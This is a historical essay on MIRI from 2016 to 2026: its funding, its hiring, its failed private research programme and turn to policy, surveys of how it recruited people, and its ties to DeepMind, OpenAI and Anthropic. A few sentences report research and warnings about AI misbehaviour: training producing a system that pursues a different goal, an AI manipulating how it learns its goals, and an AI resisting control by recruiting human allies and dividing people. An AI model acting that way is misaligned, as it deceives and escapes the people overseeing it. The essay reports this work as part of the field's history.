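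By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation that had grown out of GiveWell. That year it asked several academics and its own technical advisers to assess a selection of MIRI's recent papers, which was close to the test he had proposed five years earlier. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on its research agenda, and compared the papers to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. More tentatively, it thought the agenda had little potential to reduce the danger compared with other work it could fund.

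The reviewers could judge the quality of the mathematics better than its relevance to superintelligence, which nobody could test. The advisers included Steinhardt, Amodei and Paul Christiano, who had helped produce the main result of MIRI's first workshop. It is therefore hard to dismiss the advisers' verdict as coming from people who had never understood the problem.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite what it called strong reservations, partly because MIRI had drawn attention to the problem so early. MIRI welcomed the money as its largest grant so far and acknowledged that the two organisations disagreed about the research.

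That September MIRI published "Logical Induction", which the reviewers had not assessed. It describes a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The probabilities work like market prices, and the method adjusts them so that no trader whose strategy a computer can run reasonably quickly could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. An outside machine learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy respected praised the paper highly. Although academic judgement had counted against MIRI in 2016, this praise was one reason Open Philanthropy gave it a further $3.75 million over three years in 2017.

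### Comparing the two routes

| | Blogs and workshops | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Overcoming Bias, 2006 | FHI, 2005 |
| First sizeable technical effort | MIRI's new research team, 2014 | Musk's grants, 2015; Russell's centre, 2016 |
| Scale | 35 workshop participants in 2013; 4 full-time technical researchers by March 2015 | 37 funded projects in July 2015 |
| Seniority | 3 of the 35 were assistant professors or above | Professors led the Berkeley centre and many of the projects |
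| Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant | $500,000 for one year | About $5.6 million over five years for the Berkeley centre |
| Choice of subject | MIRI's staff decided | Researchers decided, but needed publications and grants |

The academic route started slowly and then grew much faster. For its first nine years FHI had Oxford's name and a respected director, but no large field formed around it. This counts against the critics of 2010, who implied that better credentials would soon have attracted researchers. Neural networks made rapid progress after 2012, and powerful AI began to seem much less remote. The same approach to professors might have failed in 2008, however polite the Institute had been.

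The academic lead was smaller than the number of projects suggests, because many of them dealt with nearer-term problems, such as the reliability of existing software, or with law and economics. Few of the researchers were working on how to control a superintelligence. But MIRI's narrower focus was an advantage only if it had chosen the right problems, and Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that it had.

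The difference in money is also smaller than it looks, because the Berkeley grant was spread over five years. It came to about $1.1 million a year, roughly twice what MIRI received for its one year. MIRI could also raise money from its readers, a source of income that no university department had. Muehlhauser guessed that the Harry Potter novel accounted for a fifth to a quarter of the donations in MIRI's summer 2011 appeal.

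Independence was the clearest advantage of staying outside academia. MIRI could spend two months of its researchers' time explaining one problem without worrying about tenure or teaching. FHI had to follow Oxford's rules, and in 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring or raising funds. It closed in April 2024.

None of these figures shows what either route would have achieved alone, because the two shared people, money and ideas from the start. FHI had lent its name to the blog where Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences. It hosted MIRI's workshop in November 2013, and its researcher Stuart Armstrong had attended the Institute's decision theory workshop in 2010. Daniel Dewey was a research associate of the Institute before he moved to FHI, and he, Russell and Tegmark wrote the research questions attached to the Puerto Rico letter.

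The exchange was closest over *Superintelligence*. In its review of strategy work in 2013, MIRI reported that its staff had spent more than 100 hours commenting on drafts. Shulman and Muehlhauser had both written papers with Bostrom, and MIRI planned to promote the book and publish a reading guide. It expected the book to reach researchers it had not been able to reach itself. Graduate students were already asking MIRI for research topics, but "experienced professors are not yet knocking down our door".

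## Where the recruits went, 2014–2026

The blogs and workshops were meant to give MIRI a research team. Between 2014 and 2020, MIRI built a team that had about twenty people at its largest. MIRI's leaders then gave up on the team's main project, and the organization turned to public communication and policy. Other recruits from the workshops, the essays or the Harry Potter novel went to work on AI safety elsewhere.

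### Growing to twenty researchers

MIRI reached four full-time technical researchers in 2015. That year it told donors that it was "recruiting aggressively" and would soon need more money to keep hiring. It also continued to hire people who had attended the early workshops. Mihaly Barasz, who attended the first one in 2012, and Abram Demski, who attended one in July 2013, both later became research fellows.

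At the end of 2017, MIRI set a goal of hiring about ten new research staff in two years. After the first year, it had added two. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) counted three, including Edward Kmett, a well-known developer in the programming language Haskell, and predicted six to eight by the end of 2019. That December, MIRI (2019) reported eight, with a ninth due in February 2020 who would bring the research team to 20, including one person on a six-month trial.

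Most of the new hires and trial employees came through AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a new series of workshops that MIRI ran with CFAR. Each lasted four and a half days, and MIRI paid all the expenses. MIRI held eight in 2019 and planned ten for 2020. The workshops were for programmers, whom MIRI needed because much of its work was now in Haskell, whereas the 2013 workshops had gathered mathematicians to work on a few open problems. The latest recruits included Jeremy Schlatter, an engineer who had worked at Google and OpenAI, and Rafe Kennedy, who was already part of the wider community and had been studying existential risk independently at the Effective Altruism Hotel.

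A lack of money no longer limited MIRI as it had in 2013. MIRI spent about $6 million in 2019, mostly on salaries. That was twelve times what the Institute had spent in a year around 2011.

### Keeping the research private

The hiring was for a research programme MIRI had started in 2017. Nate Soares, by then executive director, wanted new foundations for AI systems whose goals people could reliably set. He hoped to avoid gradient descent, the method used to train modern neural networks by gradually adjusting their internal numbers to reduce errors. The project was closer to the Institute's original ambition than its mathematical work in 2013 had been, because it involved writing software as well as proving theorems.

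Hardly anyone outside MIRI saw the results. MIRI's *2018 update* (2018) announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", so a result would stay inside MIRI unless somebody made a specific case for releasing it. Soares explained the main worry by comparing MIRI's possible discoveries to interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic uses a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, which shows how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and if MIRI's discoveries were like that, it should publish them as widely as possible. Probability theory helped researchers invent modern machine learning, though nobody could have predicted this from the theory alone. Publishing a discovery of that kind might help someone build a dangerous system sooner, and MIRI did not think it could tell in advance which kind it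 would find.

He had more practical reasons too. Explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders takes time, as MIRI had found with its paper on tiling agents. Researchers also reported that they could "think more freely" at closed retreats, where they did not have to consider how every idea might be misused before mentioning it to a colleague.

These are sensible reasons for caution with particular results, but a general policy of secrecy took away the evidence that outsiders had used to judge MIRI. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had based their criticism in 2016 on published papers, and it made a much larger grant in 2017 partly because an outside expert had praised another paper. After 2018 donors mostly had to take MIRI's word for its progress. One exception was the work of Evan Hubinger, who joined in 2019 after an internship with Paul Christiano at OpenAI and kept his research public. "Risks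 from Learned Optimization", on which he was lead author, describes how training an AI for one goal might produce a system that pursues another.

In the same update, Soares stressed that MIRI's aim was research, not influencing the field or persuading anyone. He thought most AI safety work was already either outreach or research chosen partly to draw people in, and that MIRI was better at working on the problem directly.

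### "Largely failed"

In December 2019 Soares told donors that the work had gone more slowly than he expected but that he sensed "steady progress". A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. They had come to think it was moving too slowly, given how soon they expected human-level AI. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others started different experiments.

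Soares did not know whether the team had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind the idea was wrong. The answer affects how to judge the recruitment plan, because better recruits might have made a good but badly executed idea work, but if the theory was wrong, they would only have failed sooner. People outside MIRI cannot tell which explanation is right, because most of the work is still unpublished.

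MIRI's public research from these years is easier to assess. *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the most respected journals in its field, accepted "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper by Soares and Ben Levinstein. Scott Garrabrant developed Cartesian frames, a way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel worked on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one has considered. MIRI's readers in 2011 would have recognised all three as the kind of work Yudkowsky had wanted. But MIRI said its public output was not representative of its research, and none of these results solved the problem of making a powerful AI safe.

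MIRI's staff was largest and its spending highest, at $7.7 million, in the year its research failed. The Institute had spent twenty years trying to get enough money and able people. The research failed even when it had a reasonable amount of both, so a shortage of staff had not been its only obstacle.

### From research back to outreach

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan, started to change direction in 2023, and announced a new strategy early in 2024. The new objectives were an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, communication with a broad audience, and research, which would probably have a lower priority than the other two. MIRI's leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, but had become slightly more hopeful about governments because the release of ChatGPT had led politicians to take the danger more seriously.

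The change came with new management. Malo Bourgon, who had worked at MIRI longer than anyone except Yudkowsky, became chief executive in 2023, and Soares became president.

One staff member disagreed with the strategy in a note added to the announcement, arguing that MIRI was still better suited to research in the longer run and should hire more people to do experiments. A reader on the EA Forum asked whether staff whom MIRI had probably hired for technical ability could do policy work, which might need quite different skills. Another predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and put people off technical research.

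The new strategy also reversed an early conclusion of the Institute, which had turned to essays about rationality because people who heard the argument about AI directly did not seem to follow it. In 2023, MIRI was surprised to find that many non-specialists' first reactions were "quite reasonable and grounded". By then, anyone could talk to a capable AI, and the heads of three leading AI companies had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. A direct appeal might therefore still have failed in 2006, but once people could see what AI could do, many could follow the argument without years of reading about cognitive bias.

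By December 2025, MIRI had a communications team of about seven, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and a governance team (MIRI 2025). It continued to support "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". Its 2026 budget was about $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, which now included most of its governance work. In the same document, MIRI describes technical research as its main focus from 2000 to about 2022, but in its 2024 announcement it had described blogs and conferences as its primary focus from about 2006 to 2012.

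In the first half of 2026 MIRI launched AI StopWatch, a daily AI news and commentary channel. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), it covers subjects such as jobs and privacy in the hope that readers who come for those will listen to the arguments about extinction. This is again indirect outreach, using news instead of rationality. A workshop at a major machine learning conference also accepted six new papers from MIRI's governance team.

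Supporters from MIRI's research years kept giving after it changed course. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 people gave $1.8 million in its first fundraiser in six years, with 62 per cent of the money coming from 155 returning donors. The larger donors include an Edwin Evans, presumably the supporter who gave $7,000 in the spring of 2004. Early in 2026, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. Together with the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

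### Recruits who worked elsewhere

Paul Christiano has had the most prominent career of anyone who attended the first workshop in November 2012. He went on to lead OpenAI's research on alignment, now the usual name for the problem the Institute called Friendly AI. At OpenAI he did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's answers and the system learns to give the kind they prefer. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) credits him with inventing the method, though he had several co-authors. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and was head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

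Christiano now heads the Alignment Research Center. In September 2026 he also joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, where he serves on the safety and security committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He asked people to judge the companies by behaviour that outsiders can verify. In November he gave the annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where he warned that an AI resisting control could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

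It is unclear how much credit MIRI deserves for this. The workshop shows that Christiano was working on MIRI's problems early in his career, years before most of the field existed, but not that MIRI got him interested. He was presumably already known for thinking about such things when MIRI invited him to a meeting of four people. He later tried to make machine learning safe, while MIRI looked for a replacement for it, and in 2016 he was one of the technical advisers when Open Philanthropy reached its low opinion of MIRI's papers. Even so, MIRI's 2018 update described him as a "top-tier researcher" who was working directly on the core of the problem, although he worked for another organization.

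People also moved between MIRI and other organisations, so a count of who worked where in a given year would miss much of this movement. Hubinger went from Christiano's team at OpenAI to MIRI, and Schlatter had been at OpenAI before him. Stuart Armstrong stayed at FHI while he was a MIRI research associate. In 2020 he and three DeepMind researchers published a paper on how an AI could manipulate the process by which it learns its goals. MIRI also helped set up a shared office for other groups, including the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. It often advised researchers and engineers who did not fit its own narrow requirements to apply to Redwood.

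MIRI said its workshops for programmers had led to "a good number" of hires, both at MIRI and at other AI safety organisations, but it gave no figure. A list of individual careers would favour people who became well known, so surveys are a better way to estimate how important each route was.

### Open Philanthropy's survey

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy ran an invitation-only survey of people who did longtermist work or might do so. (Longtermists give great weight to the far future, and many of them work on existential risks such as AI.) The staff asked advisers in fields such as AI safety, biosecurity and the building of the rationalist and effective altruist communities to suggest people with especially valuable careers ahead of them. Advisers were supposed to choose people so promising that they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite charity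 to keep any one of them from being barred from the field.

According to Open Philanthropy, 217 of the 242 people it invited replied, an unusually high rate for a questionnaire that took about three hours. Each could keep $200 or send it to charity. Open Philanthropy found that 39 per cent of respondents had a doctorate or were working towards one, and that 61 per cent had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities.

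The survey named 34 organisations, authors and meeting places and asked how each had affected the respondent's ability to do good. Open Philanthropy turned the answers into "impact points":

| Answer | Helped | Hindered |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly | 1 | −1 |
| No qualifier | 3 | −3 |
| A lot (up to three choices) | 10 | −10 |

If a respondent said that Yudkowsky's writing had helped a lot, LessWrong had helped and a CFAR workshop had slightly hindered, those items would get 10, 3 and -1 points respectively. If someone ticked both "helped" and "slightly hindered" for the same item, the staff averaged the two scores to get 1 point. They then divided each item's total by the total for all items. In a second version, they gave more weight to respondents whose careers their advisers expected to do the most good.

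No item got more than 10 per cent of the points, but the highest-scoring item got about 40 times as many as the lowest. The staff had thought a few efforts might prove more than 100 times as valuable as the rest, but the answers did not support this. The staff also used three other measures, such as how often people named something before seeing the list. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose puts Yudkowsky's works among the seven influences that most consistently did well across several measures, along with FHI, Nick Bostrom's works and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. LessWrong and CFAR were in a second group, which did very well on some measures and less well on others. MIRI was also on the list of 34, but Rose does not place it in either group.

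This is the best evidence that the indirect strategy reached useful people. Yudkowsky finished the Sequences in 2009, but Rose thinks most of the effects in the survey happened between 2015 and 2018. The essays and the novel were therefore still influencing promising people years after the Institute stopped focusing on outreach. The survey also counted Yudkowsky's writing separately from LessWrong, the site that hosted most of it, so neither score measures their combined effect.

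The respondents described how they first came across effective altruism or related ideas, including rationality and existential risk. Personal contact was the most common answer, and Open Philanthropy judged that another person had played some part in 36 per cent of cases. LessWrong and the Harry Potter novel had introduced a somewhat larger share of these respondents than of effective altruists in general. School or university classes accounted for only about 4 per cent, and Slate Star Codex, the blog Scott Alexander started after leaving LessWrong, for less than that. Open Philanthropy's staff used some judgement in assigning the categories. If a friend casually recommended the novel and the respondent then read all of it and moved on to LessWrong, they credited the novel and not the friend.

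The survey's biases do not all point the same way. It reached people who had succeeded, so it provides little evidence about readers whom the same essays put off. Respondents more often reported bad feelings about rationalist organisations and writings than about the others, even when the overall effect was good. The advisers chose people they knew, and some advisers worked for organisations on the list, which probably favoured people who had come through the existing networks. The staff also preferred people who had become prominent since 2017. This biases the survey against the Institute's strategy, because many people who arrived through Overcoming Bias or the early LessWrong had entered the field too early to qualify.

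Memory and prompting also affected the answers. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth named one organisation or work as most important when answering freely and a different one after seeing the list. The staff recommended weighting the four measures equally because they had no good way to choose between them.

### A falling share of newcomers

The EA Surveys cover many more people. Researchers at the think tank Rethink Priorities have run them on and off since 2014, and anyone involved in effective altruism can answer. In 2014, 39.1 per cent of respondents had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, more than through any other source. Moss reported in *EA Survey 2019* that LessWrong's share had fallen to 9.6 per cent by 2019, equal to that of 80,000 Hours. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* found that it had fallen by another one or two percentage points, while personal contact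 had risen to 16.3 per cent and 80,000 Hours to 12.8 per cent.

Sleegers and Moss found in *EA Survey 2022* that LessWrong and Alexander's blog, now called Astral Codex Ten, had become less common ways of first hearing about effective altruism. Among respondents who first heard of it from a book, the Harry Potter novel ranked third, behind the works of the philosophers Peter Singer and William MacAskill. By 2024 Astral Codex Ten's share had recovered from 4.4 to 8.4 per cent. If Alexander's blog counts as a product of LessWrong, where he made his name, the community's influence on newcomers had shrunk less than LessWrong's own figures suggest.

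A source's share can shrink even if it brings in as many people as before. The 2020 survey had just over 2,000 respondents and the 2022 survey more than 3,500, so a site that had introduced 200 of them each time would have dropped from 10 per cent to less than 6 per cent. Other routes were also growing quickly, with help from large donors. One reader of the 2022 results pointed out that Open Philanthropy had spent at least $211 million on building the longtermist side of the movement. The same reader suspected that LessWrong's users had become less fond of effective altruism and so less likely to fill in its surveys. Sleegers and Moss warned that people from some sources may leave the movement faster than people from others.

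The EA Surveys also cover a slightly different group from the one the Institute wanted to recruit. Many effective altruists work on global poverty or animal welfare, and some AI safety researchers don't consider themselves effective altruists. A programmer who read LessWrong and went straight into AI safety might not appear in these figures.

### How many would have come anyway?

Even a perfect record of who first found the ideas through the blogs would overstate the blogs' effect, because some of those people would have found the ideas another way. An estimate of that effect should exclude them.

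In the 2019 survey, for example, 2,137 people said where they had first heard of effective altruism, and 9.6 per cent of them, or about 205, named LessWrong. The proportions in the first column below are assumed for illustration, since nobody has measured them.

| Assumed proportion who would have come anyway | People LessWrong added | Share of all 2,137 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 205 | 9.6% |
| A quarter | 154 | 7.2% |
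| Half | 103 | 4.8% |
| Three quarters | 51 | 2.4% |

The estimate for a quarter is three times the estimate for three quarters, so the assumption matters more than any likely error in the survey. Open Philanthropy's survey offers a little evidence about the assumption. Thirteen of the 217 respondents (6 per cent) mentioned that they had discovered two sets of ideas separately, for example LessWrong and GiveWell, and only later learned they were connected. Most of these people would probably have become involved without one of the two. Open Philanthropy thought the real proportion was much higher, because it had not asked about this directly.

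The right assumption also depends on when someone arrived. In 2009, people interested in the dangers of advanced AI had few places to meet, and many might never have found each other without LessWrong. By 2015, *Superintelligence* was in bookshops, 80,000 Hours was giving career advice, and newspapers were covering AI risk. Someone who arrived later was therefore more likely to have become involved without LessWrong. But the Institute had contributed to some of these other routes, including through its staff's comments on drafts of *Superintelligence*, so they would not all have existed in the same form without it.

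The table leaves out two effects that would raise the estimate. LessWrong may have brought some people in years earlier than they would otherwise have come, and an extra five years of work was valuable when the field was tiny. It also brought people in indirectly, through friends. In the 2019 survey, 14 per cent of respondents, about 299 people, first heard of effective altruism from a personal contact. If one in five of those contacts had come from LessWrong, again only an illustration, the site would deserve some credit for about 60 more people.

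All these sums count each person equally, unlike the Institute's plan. Yudkowsky was looking for a handful of exceptional researchers and was willing to lose almost everyone else who read him. If a few people like Christiano account for most of the good the recruits have done, the result depends mainly on whether those few would have worked on AI safety without the blogs and workshops. Working that out takes a detailed history of each person's career, and even they may not know the answer.

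## Influence on funders, AI companies and politics

The Institute wanted to recruit people to help it build a Friendly AI. Some of the people it influenced instead founded, funded or joined the companies that now build the most powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky wants governments to shut down that work, so the plan's largest effects may be ones he regrets.

### Thiel's and Tallinn's money

According to figures the Institute's staff gave Karnofsky in February 2011, Peter Thiel had supplied between 36 and 50 per cent of its income over the previous year. New Savanna's *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) interprets parts of his talk at the Oxford Union as signs that he later regretted this support, although the blogger calls this reading "speculative and somewhat polemical".

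Jaan Tallinn's case is clearer, because he said that the Institute had brought the problem of Friendly AI to his attention. He went on to fund much of the field and also invested in AI companies. His investment fund joined DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up owning about 1 per cent of the company, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large round. His policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety.

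MIRI's largest gifts came from cryptocurrency. It reported in 2021 that an anonymous donor had given about $15.6 million and that Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of Ethereum, had given about $4.4 million. It is unknown how much of this money the blogs and the novel brought in.

### DeepMind's first investor

In 2010 Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman were looking for money to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything the brain can. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that all three were connected to Yudkowsky, who introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Legg was an early LessWrong user who had given talks about the danger of AGI.

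Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis at length for a biography, described the meeting at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. In his account, Hassabis went to San Francisco for the Singularity Summit and met Thiel there. He knew Thiel loved chess, so he talked about the balance between the bishop and the knight and did not mention his company. Thiel invited him to pitch it at his house the next day. Metz and colleagues set the chess conversation at a party in Thiel's living room, but the accounts agree on the year, the investor and the chess.

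Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million at the time) in DeepMind. If Mallaby is right that this bought half the company, the deal valued DeepMind at about $4.5 million. Google bought it for about $650 million in 2014.

This is the best documented of the links, and there is some evidence that the meeting mattered. Mallaby said that Hassabis had "no plan B", because nobody else was crazy enough to back an AI company whose first product was more than a decade away. Thiel was also an unlikely backer for a London company. According to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), Hassabis recalled that Thiel had never invested outside the United States, and perhaps never outside the West Coast.

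On the other hand, Hassabis told Metz and colleagues that he had been preparing for the meeting for a year, and someone that determined might have reached Thiel without Yudkowsky or the Summit. But Thiel had been funding the Institute for about five years by then, and its arguments may be part of why he took a pitch about AGI seriously.

### OpenAI

DeepMind's funding led indirectly to its first major rival. About two years after the investment, Hassabis met Elon Musk at a conference that Thiel's fund had organised. Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars in case something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there. Musk had not considered this, and soon bought shares in DeepMind to monitor the technology.

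Musk lost that position when Google bought the company. In the summer of 2015 he also fell out with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who thought that if machines outcompeted humans, the best would have won. A few months later, Musk and Sam Altman founded OpenAI as a non-profit alternative to Google.

Altman called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision to start OpenAI", according to a New York Times profile that also appeared in DT Next as *DoomsdAI*. Digital Wala India's *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) quotes him as saying in the same public statement that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. Altman added that Yudkowsky had got many people in the field interested in AGI.

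Altman was there when OpenAI began, so his account is some evidence. But he was writing about Yudkowsky, who thinks OpenAI will kill everyone, and the report on Digital Wala India says Altman may have been trolling. Metz and colleagues, who spoke to more than 80 people, attribute OpenAI's founding to Musk's quarrel with Page and his loss of DeepMind. Yudkowsky probably did contribute, but mostly indirectly, through DeepMind and the general alarm about superintelligence that Musk had come to share.

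The community's ties to the staff are easier to establish. Paul Christiano had posted on LessWrong since 2010 and attended the Institute's first research workshop before he joined OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky took a seat on its board. The journalist who wrote the New York Times profile routinely meets employees of top AI companies who admit, a little sheepishly, that the Harry Potter novel inspired their choice of career, though nobody has counted how many such employees there are.

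### Anthropic

Dario Amodei led OpenAI's work on large language models. He thought OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft was making it too commercial, and he and some colleagues asked the board to remove Altman. When that failed, they left, and in 2021 a group of about 15 founded Anthropic. Metz and colleagues write that the new company planned to build AI with the tight controls effective altruists wanted.

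Its early money came partly from the same circles. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, invested alongside Tallinn. Sam Bankman-Fried, then the best-known donor in effective altruism, later bought $500 million of non-voting shares. Tallinn doubts that his investment made much difference. He thinks the founders could easily have raised as much from ordinary venture capitalists, but they preferred investors who would not press them for profit. He concedes that sympathetic backers may have helped with the first hires.

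Anthropic's leaders have since played down the connection. Daniela Amodei, its president, told an interviewer that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism" and thought it a bit outdated. Her husband, Karnofsky, joined the company in January 2025. Anthropic's leaders have strong ties of friendship, marriage and money, but mainly to effective altruism. Dario Amodei's early contact with MIRI was as a sceptic, at the 2013 discussion of its strategy.

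### Effective altruism's turn to AI

The Spectator's *The end is nigh* calls Yudkowsky a key thinker for the effective altruism movement and its founders. Metz and colleagues oversimplify when they treat "effective altruists" as a later name for the rationalists. The movement also grew out of GiveWell, which looked for charities that save lives cheaply, and out of a group of Oxford philosophers who asked people to pledge part of their income to fight poverty.

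Yudkowsky's influence on the movement's later concern with AI is much clearer. In 2014, LessWrong was the most common way for survey respondents to discover effective altruism, so many newcomers must have arrived knowing the argument about superintelligence. Karnofsky's change of mind mattered even more, because he helped decide where Moskovitz's money went. He had published his doubts about the Institute in 2012, but in 2016 he wrote that he had come to think the risks of advanced AI were far more important than he once had, and Open Philanthropy made them a priority. By then *Superintelligence* had come out and neural networks were improving quickly, so the Institute was one of several influences, though it had been making the case to him since at least 2011.

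### The argument that it backfired

If Yudkowsky is right about the danger, helping to create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic was a disaster. Some of those who argue this belong to the community. Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023) quotes a LessWrong comment under the names of Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, who help run the site. The comment says the rationalist and effective altruist communities and their ideas played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of all three companies. It adds, with some uncertainty, that a world without them would feel better, and that the community probably had a large effect on how soon powerful AI will arrive.

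*What just happened?* (2026), an essay by Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, adds a second charge. Ngo argues that researchers who joined the companies to make AI safe did much of the work that made it powerful and popular:

- At OpenAI, Christiano and others developed reinforcement learning from human feedback as a step towards supervising stronger systems. It also made language models far more useful. In one OpenAI test, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times larger.
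- Amodei pushed OpenAI to build GPT-2 and then GPT-3, partly on the grounds that safety researchers needed a model good enough to discuss human values with.
- Several safety-minded researchers worked on WebGPT, a model that could look things up online, because they hoped this would make models more honest. A member of the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".
- Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where most senior staff doubted that language alone would lead to general intelligence. He helped change their minds, and in 2020 began work on the company's first large language model.
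- Anthropic's first paper presented the building of a general-purpose assistant as alignment research. The company did not yet have such an assistant to align, so it made one.

Ngo relies partly on memory and private conversations, and he is guessing at motives when he calls some of the safety arguments rationalisations. But the order of events is well documented. Hassabis has said that he did not expect human feedback to work so well, and that a real chatbot needed it.

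He argues that people who tend to bring about the opposite of what they intend should not be trusted with great power, and that their colleagues were too charitable, or too frightened, to say so. He includes himself among those colleagues, as he once voted down a post that criticised OpenAI because he was afraid of alienating the company. He does not claim to know that speeding up AI has been bad for the world.

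Little of this criticism applies to the Institute's own research. MIRI published mathematics with no obvious commercial use, and from 2018 it kept most of its results private. The criticism applies more to its outreach, which made AGI seem both possible and enormously important to ambitious young people, when the Institute had very little control over what they did about it. Yudkowsky had accepted in 2009 that most of his readers would go their own way, but he was thinking of readers who would take up other good causes.

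### What Yudkowsky thinks

Yudkowsky told the journalist Ezra Klein, in a remark quoted by Big Think, that on the day OpenAI launched he realized humanity would probably not survive. In another interview, excerpted by QuoteWise, he described crying late at night in 2015 because people had responded to the problem by calling to accelerate everything. He wrote in 2021 that nothing else Elon Musk did could make up for the harm of co-founding OpenAI. In his view, AI researchers had begun to cooperate on safety, and OpenAI turned this into a contest over who would own the technology.

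These remarks blame OpenAI's founders. They leave open whether he thinks he should have written less about AGI, or kept Hassabis away from Thiel.

### Would it have happened anyway?

The most common reply is that neural networks were going to succeed with or without the rationalists. The history of the field supports this well. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto published a system that recognised objects in photographs with surprising accuracy. Baidu, a Chinese internet company, offered them $12 million to come to Beijing. They held an auction instead, in which DeepMind soon dropped out and Google, Microsoft and Baidu bid the price up to $44 million. Large companies were competing for this talent before OpenAI existed, and for reasons unrelated to LessWrong. According to Ngo, even the first GPT model was mainly the project of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever,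 whom he does not count among the safety researchers.

The rationalist community is very unlikely to have determined whether capable AI would arrive, but it may have affected when. Mallaby says DeepMind was "super chill" about OpenAI until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, when Hassabis told him, "this is war". If OpenAI, which was founded out of fear of Google, provoked that response, then that fear sped up AI development, perhaps by a few years. No one can measure this effect, because another company might otherwise have released a popular chatbot soon afterwards.

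Christiano has defended the earlier work differently. He argues that if everyone avoids improving AI for some years while computers get cheaper and easy improvements go unused, untapped potential builds up, which researchers call an overhang. Progress could then be sudden once somebody invests, and society would have less time to adapt. He would rather transformative AI needed a $10 billion training run than a $1 billion one, because a field that already spends heavily has less room to leap ahead. He also thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations.

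Ngo finds the overhang argument too convenient, because early work usually lets people do more later. Safety researchers have used the argument to defend faster algorithms, more investment and greater public awareness. If all of these come early, little remains to slow progress afterwards. A shortage of hardware was the best candidate, but Ngo points out that AI investment made up 39 per cent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. The argument may still be right in a particular case, but it is a poor general justification for speeding up AI progress, because its defenders can always imagine a worse jump that their work prevented.

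### Do founders who know the risk behave better?

DeepMind's founders believed that understanding the danger made them the right people to build AGI. Suleyman told Metz and colleagues that the goal was to "mitigate the downsides" and he saw no contradiction. Tallinn and others argue that if worried people stay away, the work will go to people who worry less.

Some signs suggest that the founders' beliefs affected their decisions. When they sold DeepMind, they insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee its AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused these terms, so they sold to Google. Ngo, a critic, praises Anthropic for not releasing its chatbot Claude before ChatGPT. The people who made these two decisions probably gave something up, so the decisions are better evidence of their beliefs than mission statements are.

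The safeguards were weaker when large sums were at stake. DeepMind's ethics board first met in August 2015, at Musk's company SpaceX, and within months Musk was helping to found a competitor, OpenAI. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman because it no longer trusted him to build AI for humanity's benefit, then reversed itself within five days under pressure from investors and staff. Mallaby observes that all the early AI companies began with people saying they must not destroy humanity. The companies raced one another despite this shared fear, and distrust of the others' motives gave each a reason to start.

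In the New York Times profile, Yudkowsky rates OpenAI's management as noticeably worse than the rest and some of Anthropic's employees as noticeably better, but he thinks these differences make no practical difference and wants the law to treat all the companies the same. Tyler Cowen, the economist who writes Marginal Revolution, quoted the LessWrong comment to congratulate the movements on their remarkable influence, but did not share the comment's regret.

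### The 2025 book and the politicians

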